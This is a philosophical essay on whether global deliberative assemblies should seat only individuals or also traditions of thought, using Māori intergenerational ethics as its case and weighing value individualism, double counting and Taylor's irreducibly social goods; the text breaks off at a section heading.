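# Whether global deliberation about values should represent only individuals or also traditions of thought

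## What the question asks

Global deliberation is reasoned discussion, open in principle to all humanity, about which values should guide shared decisions. Eight billion people can't all take part in one discussion, so its organisers have to decide who or what to represent. Usually they represent individuals, choosing participants who together resemble the wider population. Some philosophers and political theorists would also represent traditions of thought, such as Confucianism, Catholic social teaching and liberalism. These are bodies of ideas, arguments and practices about how to live, which people carry on and dispute across generations. Others think including traditions is a mistake because nobody owes a set of ideas a hearing.

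### A world assembly and a small tradition

Global deliberation already happens on a small scale. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, 105 people from 60 countries and territories, chosen by lottery, spent 42 hours discussing food and climate change between January and March 2026. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) describes an algorithm that mirrors the world's population in geography, age, gender and exposure to climate change, with a slight tilt towards the Global South and more vulnerable places. The members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. More such assemblies may follow. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, proposed one on the speed of AI development.

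Suppose a later assembly, of the same size and chosen in much the same way, has to advise on what living people owe their ancestors and descendants. Most members will have some view about this, though perhaps not one they have had to spell out. Māori philosophy has a developed answer. Watene's *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* starts its account of that answer from *whakapapa*, literally "to place in layers", a record of the relationships that join people to one another, to the dead and the unborn, and to land and water. These relationships bring responsibilities, and *kaitiakitanga*, often translated as guardianship, is the practice of carrying them out. One way to do so is a *rāhui*, a temporary restriction that a community accepts even though it is a burden. When a disease was killing kauri trees in the Waitākere forest, the tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted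 human access so that the forest could recover.

Watene also draws on a Pacific saying that people walk backwards into the future, facing the past, because they can see the past but not what is coming. For Watene, people who face their ancestors see that they live among hopes that earlier generations formed but could not fulfil. They also see that they stand in the same position towards their own descendants, who will decide how to remember them and whether their hopes are fulfilled. On this view, future people also have power and the living depend on them, whereas discussions of justice between generations sometimes start from the powerlessness of future people. Watene's practical conclusions include temporary worldwide restrictions modelled on the rāhui and lasting legal protection for natural entities such as forests.

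This position may be wrong, or only partly right. But it is backed by arguments and has consequences for policy, so an assembly that never heard it would be missing something.

A strictly proportional lottery for an assembly of 105 would seat a Māori member in about one assembly out of every 84. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) gives the official estimate that around 932,000 people living in New Zealand identified as Māori in June 2025. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion, which makes the Māori share about 0.011%. The organisers would need some 8,800 seats to average one Māori member per assembly.

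Organizers of real lotteries weight and stratify the draw, so these figures are only a guide, and members of small peoples are sometimes selected. The 2026 assembly included Abraham Jayariyu, a leader of the Wayúu people of northern Colombia. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes him as joining to bring Indigenous knowledge into the discussion. But the lottery selected him as an individual, not as a representative of Wayúu thought. Another draw would have left out both him and that tradition, and under the rules this would not have counted as a loss.

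### Standing, evidence and representation

What this case implies about who should have seats depends on three questions that people often treat as one.

One question is whether traditions have moral standing, which means mattering for their own sake and not only for the sake of something else. If Māori philosophy died out, many people would suffer a loss. Would the tradition itself also be wronged? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* compares the parallel dispute about groups with disputes about foetuses, the dead, future generations and non-human animals. In each, people disagree about whether something is the kind of thing that can hold rights.

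A separate question, about evidence, is whether an assembly that has heard the argument from whakapapa is more likely to reach a sound view about ancestors and descendants than one that has not. Something can be valuable as evidence without mattering for its own sake. A century of rainfall records, for example, has no moral standing, but it helps a farmer plan.

Representation, meaning who gets a seat or a vote, is a separate question from who or what matters morally. Infants matter as much as anyone and do not vote. A viewpoint can also be given a place without mattering in its own right. The Catholic Church long had an office called the Devil's Advocate, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) cites this office as a place for a viewpoint that perhaps nobody held. No one thought that leaving the viewpoint out would wrong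 it. The two political theorists would themselves give seats to discourses, a term explained below, but they see no need to credit discourses with any moral standing beyond that of the people who subscribe to them.

Since the questions are distinct, a person can combine the answers in several ways.

| Who ultimately matters? | Do traditions supply reasons that a sample of persons would miss? | Who gets a seat? | In the opening case |
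|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals only | Rarely | Persons | The lottery runs and the organisers add nothing |
| Individuals only | Often | Persons | Māori philosophers give evidence and do not vote |
| Individuals only | Often | Persons and traditions | Māori philosophy has a seat because of what the others may learn |
| Individuals and some traditions | Either answer | Persons and traditions | Māori philosophy has a seat in its own right |
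| Individuals and some traditions | Either answer | Persons | The law protects the tradition, but nobody can be trusted to vote for it |

Value individualism, the view that only individuals have ultimate moral standing, is compatible with giving traditions seats. This combination, in the middle of the table, is the one most likely to surprise readers. A value individualist who thinks that including a Māori philosopher would help the members decide better, and so serve people better, has good reason to offer the philosopher a seat. The serious rival to this arrangement is in the second row. If the only worry is that the assembly will miss an argument, good briefing papers and expert witnesses might be enough, and assemblies chosen by lottery already hear from experts. Anyone who favours seats has to explain what a seat adds to a hearing. One possible reply is that organisers choose the witnesses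 and may not know what they are leaving out.

Some combinations make little sense. For example, someone who thinks traditions have no standing and add no reasons has little basis for giving them seats, except perhaps as a bargain to keep their adherents from leaving.

### What part of a person to represent

If the assembly represents individuals, it must still decide whether to consider their preferences, interests, considered values or moral judgements. Suppose a fisher whose reef is running low on fish would rather fish this month than wait. That is a *preference*, a ranking of one option above another, and it can come from anything, including a loan payment due on Friday. Her *interest* is whatever would in fact make her life go better, whether or not she wants it, and it may well lie in letting the fish recover. She also cares about handing on the reef as her grandparents handed it to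 her. If she would still endorse this after thinking it over and hearing objections, it is a *considered value*. She may also believe that nobody, herself included, has the right to empty a reef that later people will need. That is a *moral judgement*, a claim about what people ought to do. Because she applies it to others as well as herself, they can dispute it.

An opinion poll on fishing bans would probably pick up the first of these and might lose the rest. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper on fitting AI systems and institutions to what people value. A preference ranking mixes values with impulse, social pressure and addiction without showing which is which. Someone who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. A ranking also leaves out reasons. In their example, one side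 of a divided community argues that free speech helps people find the truth, and the other argues that human dignity and safety come first. Each side could respond to the other's argument, but a system that records only preferences will show just that group A ranks free speech above content moderation and group B ranks it below, which makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste.

Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences, for instance by setting aside choices people make under addiction or by correcting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to set aside requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the rankings cannot supply. This seems right, but an individualist can accept it and ask the people concerned to make that judgement themselves.

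Dryzek and Niemeyer also find the word "preference" too narrow for what people bring to politics. They cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff's example of people who would enjoy a ski resort as customers but, as citizens, oppose building it in a wilderness. Representing such people requires knowing more than what they would buy.

The phrase "represent individuals" covers procedures ranging from counting clicks to months of argument among people who give their reasons. Showing that polls oversimplify the Māori position is an objection to counting preferences, but not to the view that only persons should have seats, because a Māori member of the assembly could state the position in full. The remaining problem is that an assembly chosen by lottery will usually not include a Māori member.

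### Traditions, groups, cultures and discourses

Much confusion also comes from the word "tradition", which slides easily into "people", "culture" or "church". The Māori case shows why it should not.

Māori are an ethnic group, and in New Zealand's official statistics a person belongs to an ethnic group by identifying with it. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand* defines descent by genealogy instead, and reports 978,246 people of Māori descent in the 2023 census. RNZ notes that a person may acknowledge Māori descent and choose not to identify as Māori, and that 59% of those who identified as Māori in that census also identified with another ethnicity. Neither figure measures how many people accept kaitiakitanga as a guide to public policy. Presumably some Māori reject it and some people with no Māori ancestor find it convincing. The one hundredth of a seat worked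 out above was therefore for a member of an ethnic group, who might not have wanted to speak about ancestors.

A *culture* is a group's wider way of life, including its language, manners, food, songs and crafts. One example is the Māori question for asking people who they are, which Watene notes can translate literally as "who are your waters?" People can use this greeting all their lives without defending any thesis. But the line between culture and thought is not sharp, since Watene cites the greeting to show that it preserves a view of people as bound to places and ancestors. A rough test is whether it makes sense to ask for an argument. It makes sense to ask for one about why living people should make sacrifices for their descendants, but it would be odd to ask for one in support of a lullaby.

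Groups differ in how far they can act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French distinguished an aggregate, such as the people at a bus stop, from a group with rules, offices and a way of making decisions, such as the Red Cross. The second kind, an *organisation*, can send a delegate, and it will be clear whom the delegate represents. The encyclopedia also describes Adina Preda's argument that only groups with such procedures can act intentionally as groups. On her theory, ethnic and linguistic groups therefore hold no rights as groups. Traditions of thought mostly lack these procedures. The Catholic Church is an organisation, but Catholic social teaching is a tradition that lay economists and trade unionists can develop and that people outside the Church can admire.

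Dryzek and Niemeyer define a *discourse* as a shared set of categories and assumptions through which people understand an issue, such as sustainable development. Which discourses are relevant depends on the issue, and one person may hold several, even conflicting ones. They distinguish discourses from groups defined by race, class or gender, and from interests, organised lobbies and opinions on single questions. A discourse can be recent. Sustainable development is a fairly new way of talking about the economy, and a Confucian and a liberal could both draw on it, though Confucians and liberals have been debating within their own traditions for far longer.

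That habit of internal argument is what most distinguishes a tradition of thought. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre holds in *After Virtue*, in a passage reproduced in Waggish's blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, that a tradition in good order consists partly of an argument about the goods that give it its point. "Traditions, when vital, embody continuities of conflict," he writes. His favourite small example is chess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, a beginner has to accept the standards of the game and cannot become a grandmaster just by claiming to be one, but experienced players can in time help to change those standards, and the rules of chess have changed.

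The assembly therefore cannot measure a tradition by surveying its current adherents, because the tradition's standards are partly independent of what any one adherent thinks. Anyone who asks what a tradition holds about descendants should expect an argument among its adherents, including *dissenters*, who belong to the tradition but reject some of its teachings or rules.

### Three positions

There are three positions on whether global deliberation should represent traditions of thought. The first is that it should represent only individuals, because in the end only persons matter, and people who believe in a tradition worth hearing will speak for it.

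The second would include traditions for their own sake. It rests on value collectivism, the view that some collective entities have value apart from what they contribute to individuals' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Miodrag Jovanović, who applies it to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. Those are groups of people, so extending the view to bodies of ideas requires a further argument.

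The third would include traditions for the reasons they offer, regardless of their standing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to support human flourishing, expresses a version of this idea when it credits religious and spiritual traditions with "unique, long-standing accounts of suffering, meaning and moral foundation".

The last two positions can both justify having the same chair, as they do in the opening case. They would lead to different conclusions if every member of the assembly already knew the Māori arguments thoroughly and had weighed them. A person who wanted the chair for the sake of those arguments could then give it up, but a person who thinks the tradition is owed a place would have the same reason to want it as before.

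## The case that only individuals ultimately matter

Many philosophers think nobody can owe a tradition anything, so nobody can owe Māori philosophy representation in global deliberation. In *Individual and Collective Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Michel Seymour (2025) says it would be impossible to list all the English-speaking Western authors who criticise the idea of collective rights, and he traces their criticism to disbelief in collective entities. But a person can believe that nations, churches and traditions exist and still hold that only individuals ultimately matter. This position, called value individualism, is harder to refute than the disbelief Seymour describes.

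### What value individualists claim

A much-used statement of the view comes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*. It is part of his definition of cosmopolitanism, the idea that each person matters equally and that this places obligations on everyone else. As Mikalsen (2019) restates it, the definition has three elements:

- *Individualism*: the ultimate units of concern are individual human beings and not human groups.
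- *Universality*: every living human being has this status equally.
- *Generality*: persons are ultimate units of concern for everyone, and not only for their compatriots or fellow believers.

Individualism by itself settles whether traditions matter for their own sake. A slave owner who counts only free individuals could accept it but not universality, and a nationalist who cares only about individual compatriots could accept it but not generality. Generality is the most disputed element. In *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, Steinhoff argues that Pogge's definition describes a much more demanding view, that each person owes every other person equal concern, which Pogge himself calls a non-starter. If Steinhoff is right, Pogge has to reword generality, but individualism would survive the change because it concerns who counts, not how much people must do for one another.

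In a later chapter, *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge allows that families, tribes and religious communities may be units of concern "only indirectly, in virtue of their individual members". He also holds that a moral criterion should judge policies solely on information about how individual human beings fare or how others treat them. An assembly that followed this rule when deciding whether to close a forest could consider the effects on the forest's guardians, walkers and people not yet born, but it could not count the survival of the guardians' tradition as a separate consideration.

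The German legal philosopher Dietmar von der Pfordten calls his version *normative individualism*. He holds that moral obligations can ultimately find their justification only in individuals, and that a justification must take account of all the individuals an action affects. Individuals include not only human beings but anything with aims, desires, needs or strivings, and he thinks even a plant strives when it turns its leaves to the sun. So a single kauri tree could count on this view, although the forest as a whole could not.

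Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, calls this view *value-individualism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value", and adds that for Hartney collective entities get whatever value they have from what they contribute to those lives. The view need not treat a tradition as only a means, and Hartney separates it from what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls moral individualism, which does treat collective goods that way. Singing in a choir can be part of what makes a singer's life good, not just a way to get some other benefit, such as stronger lungs. A value individualist can say the same about living as a guardian of a forest.

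*Social groups and normative individualism* also distinguishes what ultimately matters from what an evaluation may take into account. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defines normative individualism as a claim about what should count in evaluations, then explains it as the claim that only individual persons are units of ultimate moral concern. The paper accepts her explanation but doubts that it fits her definition, because even if individuals are the source of all value, an evaluation may still need to mention other things. For example, a doctor who cares only about her patients still has to know about the local water supply.

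### Egoism, atomism and the existence of groups

People often reject value individualism because they confuse it with another view, commonly egoism. The terminology adds to the confusion, since *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism* uses "value individualism" for the thesis that each person has reason to pursue his or her own well-being. Hartney's thesis is about whose lives have value, not whose life anyone should promote, so a nurse who spends forty years caring for strangers could consistently accept it. Von der Pfordten adds that individuals have altruistic desires and ideals, which count among their concerns like any others.

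The view that only individuals ultimately matter is also confused with atomism about persons, the view that people form their identities alone and then enter society to get what they already want. Kymlicka (2019), a Canadian political philosopher, reports that critics of human rights theory often accuse it of treating individuals as "context free" in this way. But individualists don't have to accept atomism. A Māori woman may have learned nearly everything she believes about forests from her grandparents, and may be unable to describe herself without naming her ancestors and her river. That explains how she came to have her values, but it doesn't show that an official who ignores them wrongs anything besides her and other people.

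*The Problem of Collective Moral Rights* (Corlett, 1994) quotes Hartney as explaining that his thesis is about where a group's value comes from, and that it could be true even if groups are something more than their members. He points out that most things in the universe are not human beings, and nobody infers from this that their value must come from something other than human lives.

Jan Narveson, another Canadian philosopher, is more sceptical about groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that only individuals can make decisions, reason or "literally have values". Even so, in *Collective Rights?* (1991), he says that his individualism leaves room for group rights in some reasonable senses of the term. His claim about decisions is open to challenge. Suppose three trustees agree to close a forest if walkers are spreading a disease and closure would stop them.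 Ana thinks both things are true. Ben accepts only that walkers spread the disease, and Cleo accepts only that closure would work. A majority says yes to each question, so if the trustees follow the majority answers, they will close the forest, even though Ben and Cleo think the conditions for closing it are not met. The board then seems to have reached a decision that is not simply the decision of most of its members.

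But such cases don't refute value individualism. The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that organised groups can be agents and even persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they nonetheless hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures, and would give groups only rights that benefit individuals. The legal theorist Dwight Newman, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, goes further and argues that groups have interests that can't be reduced to those of their members, but he still holds that the well-being of individual persons is what ultimately matters.

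### Lives that go well or badly

The most direct argument for value individualism concerns what it takes to matter.

1. Something matters for its own sake only if it has a life that can go well or badly for it.
2. Only a being with experiences has such a life.
3. Traditions have no experiences, although their adherents do.
4. So traditions do not matter for their own sake.

Few people would dispute that traditions have no experiences and, unlike groups of people, are not made up of beings who do. Von der Pfordten supports the view that only individuals ultimately matter by looking at how people react when collectives end. Nobody thought it wrong in itself that Czechoslovakia dissolved. Friends who drift apart do not wrong the friendship, and members who vote to disband a club do not wrong the club. Any wrong lies in the broken promises or disappointed expectations that individuals suffer.

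Hartney distinguishes between groups that end because their members die and groups that end because their members stop belonging. A massacre that kills the last followers of a religion is an atrocity because of what happens to them. If the last followers live on, having calmly changed their minds, it is much less clear that anyone has been wronged. People who compare the death of a tradition to the death of a person may feel some of their horror because they are thinking of cases where the followers were killed.

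The argument is weakest where it claims that only something with a life and experiences can matter. Things can go well for a company in an ordinary sense. In *What Is Group Well-Being?*, Wiland (2022) imagines a manufacturer whose good depends only on how many widgets it produces, so it could thrive while its workers became miserable. The individualist can reply that things also go well for a virus when it spreads, and nobody thinks people should help it. That reply seems good, but it shows only that doing well in this thin sense isn't enough to make something matter. It leaves open whether something could be valuable without faring well or badly at all.

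Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, leaves room for that possibility by distinguishing two kinds of value. Some beings are ends in themselves, so nobody may replace them with something better. A parent, for example, may not exchange a child for a more promising one. Other things are intrinsically good but lack this protection. Haksar suggests that only entities with an irreducible consciousness are candidates for being ends in themselves, but allows that groups may be valuable too. If this is right, the argument from experience gives strong grounds for denying that anyone can wrong a tradition, but much weaker grounds for denying that its disappearance makes the world worse. The next section discusses Charles Taylor's idea of irreducibly social goods, which would be valuable in the second way.

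Some individualists appeal to reason instead of experience, which is riskier. On a familiar Enlightenment view, people matter because they can argue, promise and criticise one another. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why do individuals matter?* points out that several human beings might together form a single "group person" with those capacities, in which case a commitment to the importance of reason would undermine a commitment to the individual human being. This is a serious objection to individualism based on reason alone. It gives less support to representing traditions, because their adherents mostly have no way of settling on a single view and often argue with one another.

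In the opening case, the assembly has to advise on what living people owe their ancestors and descendants, but Pogge's universality covers only "every living human being". Individualists can drop the word "living" without letting in any groups, since the dead and the unborn are individuals too. Descendants are easy to include because they will have experiences, but ancestors are harder. Von der Pfordten discusses patients in a coma, whose doctors can follow the wishes they expressed earlier, and this reasoning extends easily to the wishes of the dead. But anyone who extends it has to give up the idea that only beings who can now experience something have a claim on others. What matters must be that someone once had a life with aims. This seems a modest change, and it still excludes traditions, which never had such a life.

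Inherited things are harder for a value individualist to account for. Suppose a man finds the only copy of a long poem by an unknown author, reads it, and burns it to light a stove. Nobody else will ever hear of the poem, nobody else would have read it had it survived, and nobody knows what the author wanted. The fire deprived no future reader of pleasure, so the individualist must conclude that it destroyed nothing of ultimate value. Some people will accept this. Others will still feel that it was a loss, and the individualist can offer them little except the premise they already doubt.

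### Answering to the people under a norm

A separate argument starts from the fact that shared decisions bind people who may dislike them.

1. A binding norm needs a justification that its supporters can address to those who must live under it.
2. Only someone who can weigh reasons, and accept or reject them, can be the audience for a justification.
3. Only individuals can ultimately do this, because collectives ask for justifications on behalf of their members.
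4. So the justification of a norm must ultimately address individuals.

Von der Pfordten's main argument for this view rests on an asymmetry between collectives and individuals. When a company's managers defend a plan, we can always ask whether it serves the employees and shareholders, and when a father speaks for his family, we can ask whether the others agree. Asking whether something that serves the individuals also serves the collective does not have the same kind of moral force. If an employee says that a plan would ruin her life, nobody can answer her by showing that it suits the company. A plan that satisfies the collective must therefore still be justified to the individuals, while a justification that satisfied every individual would seem to leave nobody with a complaint.

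This argument gives a convincing reason to include individuals, but it has a gap as a reason to exclude everything else. Infants can't weigh reasons, yet a norm that harms them needs a justification. For people who can't state their will, von der Pfordten asks what they would want, or what someone like them would need, which means letting another person speak for them. If a mother can speak for her baby, it isn't clear why an elder couldn't speak for a tradition. The natural answer is that the baby has needs of its own and the tradition does not. This may well be correct, but it repeats the argument from experience, and the requirement to justify norms to people can't exclude traditions without that argument.

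The argument is also open to the objection that individualism isn't neutral. Couto (2021), in *Global Individualism and Group Agency*, says that liberalism differs from other traditions in demanding that political arrangements be justified to individuals. If so, an assembly that adopts this demand as a ground rule has sided with one tradition before hearing the others. Couto's discussion of John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, shows how much such a choice can affect the outcome. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The choosers are all individuals and, as Couto reads the theory, only the kinds of beings that can take part in the choice can benefit from it. That would help explain why Rawls's principles protect individuals and give groups nothing in their own right.

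The rule also changes the meaning of what participants say. Suppose a member tells the assembly that a river has claims on people whether or not they care about it. On von der Pfordten's account, the assembly should weigh this ideal as her concern, not as an objective truth. The other members will record that she cares deeply about the river, which is true but isn't what she said. Von der Pfordten defends this treatment partly by arguing that religious and natural-law justifications can no longer expect general acceptance. That argument may hold in a philosophy department, but it is much less promising in a global assembly, where many members live by such justifications.

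One individualist reply is that individualism needn't be especially Western in practice. Pogge argues that societies could give everyone secure access to the objects of their human rights in different ways, some through courts and others through arrangements that fit their own cultures better. This eases the worry that individualists would make every country liberal, but it doesn't make the underlying standard neutral, since Pogge still judges each arrangement by what it does for individuals.

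Kymlicka argues that where relations between ethnic and cultural groups are more or less just, indifference to human rights leaves the weak at the mercy of the powerful in their own communities. A girl whose elders want to marry her off at twelve needs a right to refuse, wherever the idea of that right came from. This is a strong reason to protect individuals, even where relations between groups are less just, though Kymlicka thinks the effect of human rights there also depends on repairing those relations. But we can protect individuals and still think that other things matter too, and even some liberals reject the claim that only individuals ultimately matter. In *Collective rights in multination states*, Seymour (2004) looks for a liberal foundation for the rights of peoples and concludes that liberals must abandon ethical individualism to make room for them.

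Defenders of individualism can also reply that no rule for representation is neutral. Organisers who gave seats to traditions would be overruling participants who think only persons count, and would need a view on which traditions deserve a place. Defenders can add that the origin of a principle does not settle whether it is true. Both points are correct, and they rule out dismissing individualism just because Europeans or liberals developed it. But its defenders still have to argue for it in the assembly, like everyone else.

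The most workable response is for organisers to give each person an equal say without asserting that only persons matter. The members can then decide whether rivers or traditions matter too. Someone who believes that rivers have claims could accept those terms, perhaps because no other way of dividing votes would be easier to defend to her opponents. This response succeeds, but it makes value individualism one of the positions under discussion rather than the rule that governs the discussion.

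### Counting people twice

Even someone unsure what ultimately matters might object that it is unfair to give a tradition its own voice, seat or vote.

1. Each person's interests should count once, and equally.
2. A tradition has no interests beyond those of its adherents.
3. A count of persons already includes the adherents' interests.
4. So giving the tradition extra weight counts its adherents' interests more than once.

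Suppose ten people vote on whether to close a forest for a year. Four belong to a tradition that favours closure, and the other six want the forest open. If the organisers add three votes for the tradition, closure wins by seven votes to six, although nobody has learned anything and nobody's interests have changed.

| Procedure | For closure | Against closure |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 4 | 6 |
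| One vote per person, plus three for the tradition | 7 | 6 |
| One vote per person, after two people hear the tradition's argument and change their minds | 6 | 4 |

With the extra votes, the four people have seven votes, or 1.75 each, while everyone else has one. Giving the other six a tradition with three votes would restore the original result, at nine to seven, but they would still have only 1.5 votes each. If all traditions get the same number of extra votes, people in small traditions gain the most.

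This argument depends on whether a tradition has no interests of its own. Hartney tests this with a case from the philosopher Michael McDonald, in which the children of a linguistic minority might do better by assimilating, but their language community would then disappear. McDonald suggests that minority-language schooling may benefit the community rather than the children. Hartney asks whether this means that the community has an interest beyond the combined interests of its members, or only that some members' interests conflict with those combined interests.

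Suppose that in a community of 100 people, ten children would each gain three units of well-being by switching languages, while the other ninety members would each lose one. The children would gain 30 and the others would lose 90, so keeping the language is better by 60. Here "the community's interest" can be a name for the total effect on its members. If each child would instead gain twelve units, the children would gain 120 and the others would still lose 90, so switching is better by 30. Anyone who still says that the community has an interest in keeping the language must mean something beyond what happens to its members.

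This also answers Perić's objection, in *Groups Have Rights*, that if individualists may point to any distant benefit to some individual, their claim that groups matter only through individuals becomes trivial. But the claim isn't trivial if it implies that people should let a language go when switching would benefit individuals more in total. Many people would find that hard to accept, which is a sign that the claim has content.

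Wiland's classification of views about group well-being shows where the double-counting argument holds. If a group's good is a function of its members' good, adding it to theirs counts their good twice. If groups have no well-being, there is nothing to add. If a group's good depends partly on its members' good and partly on something else, such as success in its mission, only the part that comes from the members is counted twice. If a group's good is entirely independent of its members' good, nothing is counted twice, but one would still need a reason to think the group's good matters.

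A value collectivist who thinks a tradition has worth of its own can therefore reject the charge of double counting, because she counts the tradition only once and her opponent leaves it out. The argument against her assumes that traditions have no such worth, which is what it needs to prove. It works much better against people who want extra weight for a tradition because of how much it means to its adherents, since that meaning is part of how their lives go and a good count of persons will already include it. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, similarly explain why people can owe an organisation gratitude or the keeping of a promise but not a vote or a right to life. They argue that such obligations arise from individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action.

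The double-counting argument fails altogether when the tradition supplies a reason. In the last row of the table, a speaker for the tradition asks the six opponents what they would want if they were inheriting a dying forest, and two of them decide that she is right. Each person still has one vote, and the strength of her reason doesn't depend on how many people already accept it. Double counting is therefore an objection only to giving a tradition extra weight in the total, and someone who wants the tradition to have a speaker without a vote can accept the whole argument. A seat with a vote is a mixed case, because its holder brings both an argument and a little extra weight.

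### Why cultures are not like species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes the argument that bears most directly on protecting traditions. In *Multiculturalism* (1994), by Charles Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, he replies to Taylor, who defends the goal of preserving a culture's distinctness "not just now but forever". Taylor has Quebec in mind, where French speakers want their descendants to go on speaking French. Habermas thinks this goal treats a culture like an endangered species, and that the comparison is mistaken.

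1. A culture continues only if the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing.
2. People can be convinced only if they are free to say no.
3. A guarantee that the culture will survive takes away that freedom.
4. So a guarantee of survival destroys what the culture needs in order to survive.

A culture survives only if children raised in it take it up, and some won't. A rare bird reproduces without having to make such a choice, so wardens can protect it by fencing off its nesting sites. Habermas says a state can make it possible for children to take up a culture but can't ensure that they do. He points to the ways of life that industrialisation destroyed in Europe, and to nineteenth-century urban culture, which kept some of its features only by changing. Even a majority culture whose members feel no threat survives by revising itself and borrowing from outsiders.

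Habermas still allows states to support minority cultures. A person's identity depends on the culture in which it formed, so protecting the person means protecting access to that culture, which can justify subsidies and self-administration. Endangered Indigenous cultures have an additional claim because a majority culture took over their countries. None of this depends on showing that a culture is excellent. But the rights belong to individuals, and they include the right to leave. The philosopher K. Anthony Appiah, writing in the same book, accepts some collective goals but agrees that indefinite cultural survival is not a legitimate one.

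The claim that cultures survive only by convincing people is too strong historically. Many have lasted for centuries because their members knew of no alternative or faced punishment for leaving. Habermas partly allows for this by speaking of cultures that have become "reflexive", whose members know that they could live otherwise. Today a great many people know this, though not all. Even among those who do, habit and family loyalty may sustain a culture as much as conviction does.

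The claim about freedom is stronger. A government that forbade people to leave a tradition might preserve its ceremonies, but the ceremonies would no longer be evidence that anyone believed in them. This matters especially for traditions of thought, which consist largely of arguments, because an argument stops working as one when nobody may reject it. Rules that limit members' freedom in this way are examples of what Kymlicka calls internal restrictions, a danger for any scheme that gives traditions power over their adherents.

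But much of what people do for traditions doesn't guarantee their survival. An archivist who records an oral philosophy forces nobody to believe it, and a reader may take it up a century after its last adherent has died. Similarly, if Māori philosophy had a speaker in a global assembly, every Māori person would still be free to disagree with the speaker, and every other member would be free to find the argument from whakapapa unconvincing. Habermas himself says that cultures renew their strength at least as much through exchanges with strangers as by setting themselves apart, and a global assembly is a reasonable place for such exchanges.

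## The case that traditions have worth of their own

Many people feel that a man who burns the only copy of a poem makes the world poorer, even if he deprives no reader of anything. They can feel the same about the loss of a tradition, while granting that a tradition has no experiences and cannot be wronged. To defend this feeling, they have to show that the loss is more than the sum of losses to particular people. Charles Taylor tried to show something like this in his 1990 essay "Irreducibly Social Goods".

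### Dams, languages and cultures

Taylor accepts that some shared goods are decomposable, which means that their value is the sum of what they do for each person. Examples are clean air, a dam that protects every household along a stream, and an army that defends all of a country's citizens or none of them. Such a good, he writes, "is a good only because it benefits individuals", and people share it because of the available technology and its cost. *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (Vuille, 2013) quotes Taylor's fantasy of a rich householder who surrounds his property with a force field against floodwater, then watches smugly as his neighbours rush to their boats.

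Taylor thinks a culture is different, and he uses language to show why. He borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the whole system of a language, and *parole*, a single act of speech. Although every act of speech has a speaker, he argues that a language is more than the total of what its speakers say, because nobody can say anything unless a system of meanings is already in place. The system also depends on speech, as Helfer and Camati (2019) explain in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, because it lasts only as long as speakers keep recreating it by talking to one another.

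Much of what people do depends on shared meanings in the same way. Someone alone on a desert island can raise a hand and move it from side to side, but waving hello takes a society in which the movement counts as a greeting. Taylor's own example is a village of Neolithic farmers in Syria. They could not have built a pyramid because they had too few workers, a problem we can imagine ways around. They also could not have called a neighbour sophisticated, however many workers they had, because nothing they said would have counted as saying so. A rāhui, the temporary restriction described earlier, seems to depend on shared meanings too, since staying out of a forest counts as observing a rāhui only in a community that recognises one.

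Taylor then turns from acts to goods. Some people value dealing with others frankly and as equals, which in medieval Japan might have seemed incomprehensible or even wrong. Others value authentic self-expression, an ideal that earlier ages had no words for. These things can be good in the way they are only within a particular culture. So if they are good, Taylor argues, the culture that makes them possible is good too, other things being equal. He concludes that it is good in itself, because these goods could not exist without it. A dam, by contrast, is good only as a means, since something else could hold back the flood. And because the culture is a feature of the whole society, Taylor holds that its goodness is irreducibly social.

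Taylor's argument depends heavily on the qualification "other things being equal". A code of honour makes some kinds of courage possible, but also duelling. If a culture is good because of the good acts it allows, it must be bad to the extent that it allows cruel ones. So even if Taylor's argument succeeds, it does not show that every tradition has worth, and someone would have to judge them case by case.

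Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, insists that Taylor does not treat collectivities as moral persons, and reads him as accepting that goods can only be good for individuals. Taylor adds that some things are good for "us" and not just for you and for me. Friendship is one, since it is in trouble as soon as one friend stops valuing it. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that nothing can be good for a group as such, because a group has no interests beyond those of its members. Keba replies that Taylor never claimed otherwise.

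If Keba's reading is right, Taylor's view poses little challenge to value individualists, because they can agree that nobody enjoys a friendship alone. But Taylor also calls culture intrinsically good and denies that all goods are ultimately the goods of individuals. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Keba's reading, and the difference matters when a tradition has no adherents left.

### Whether a condition of something good is itself good

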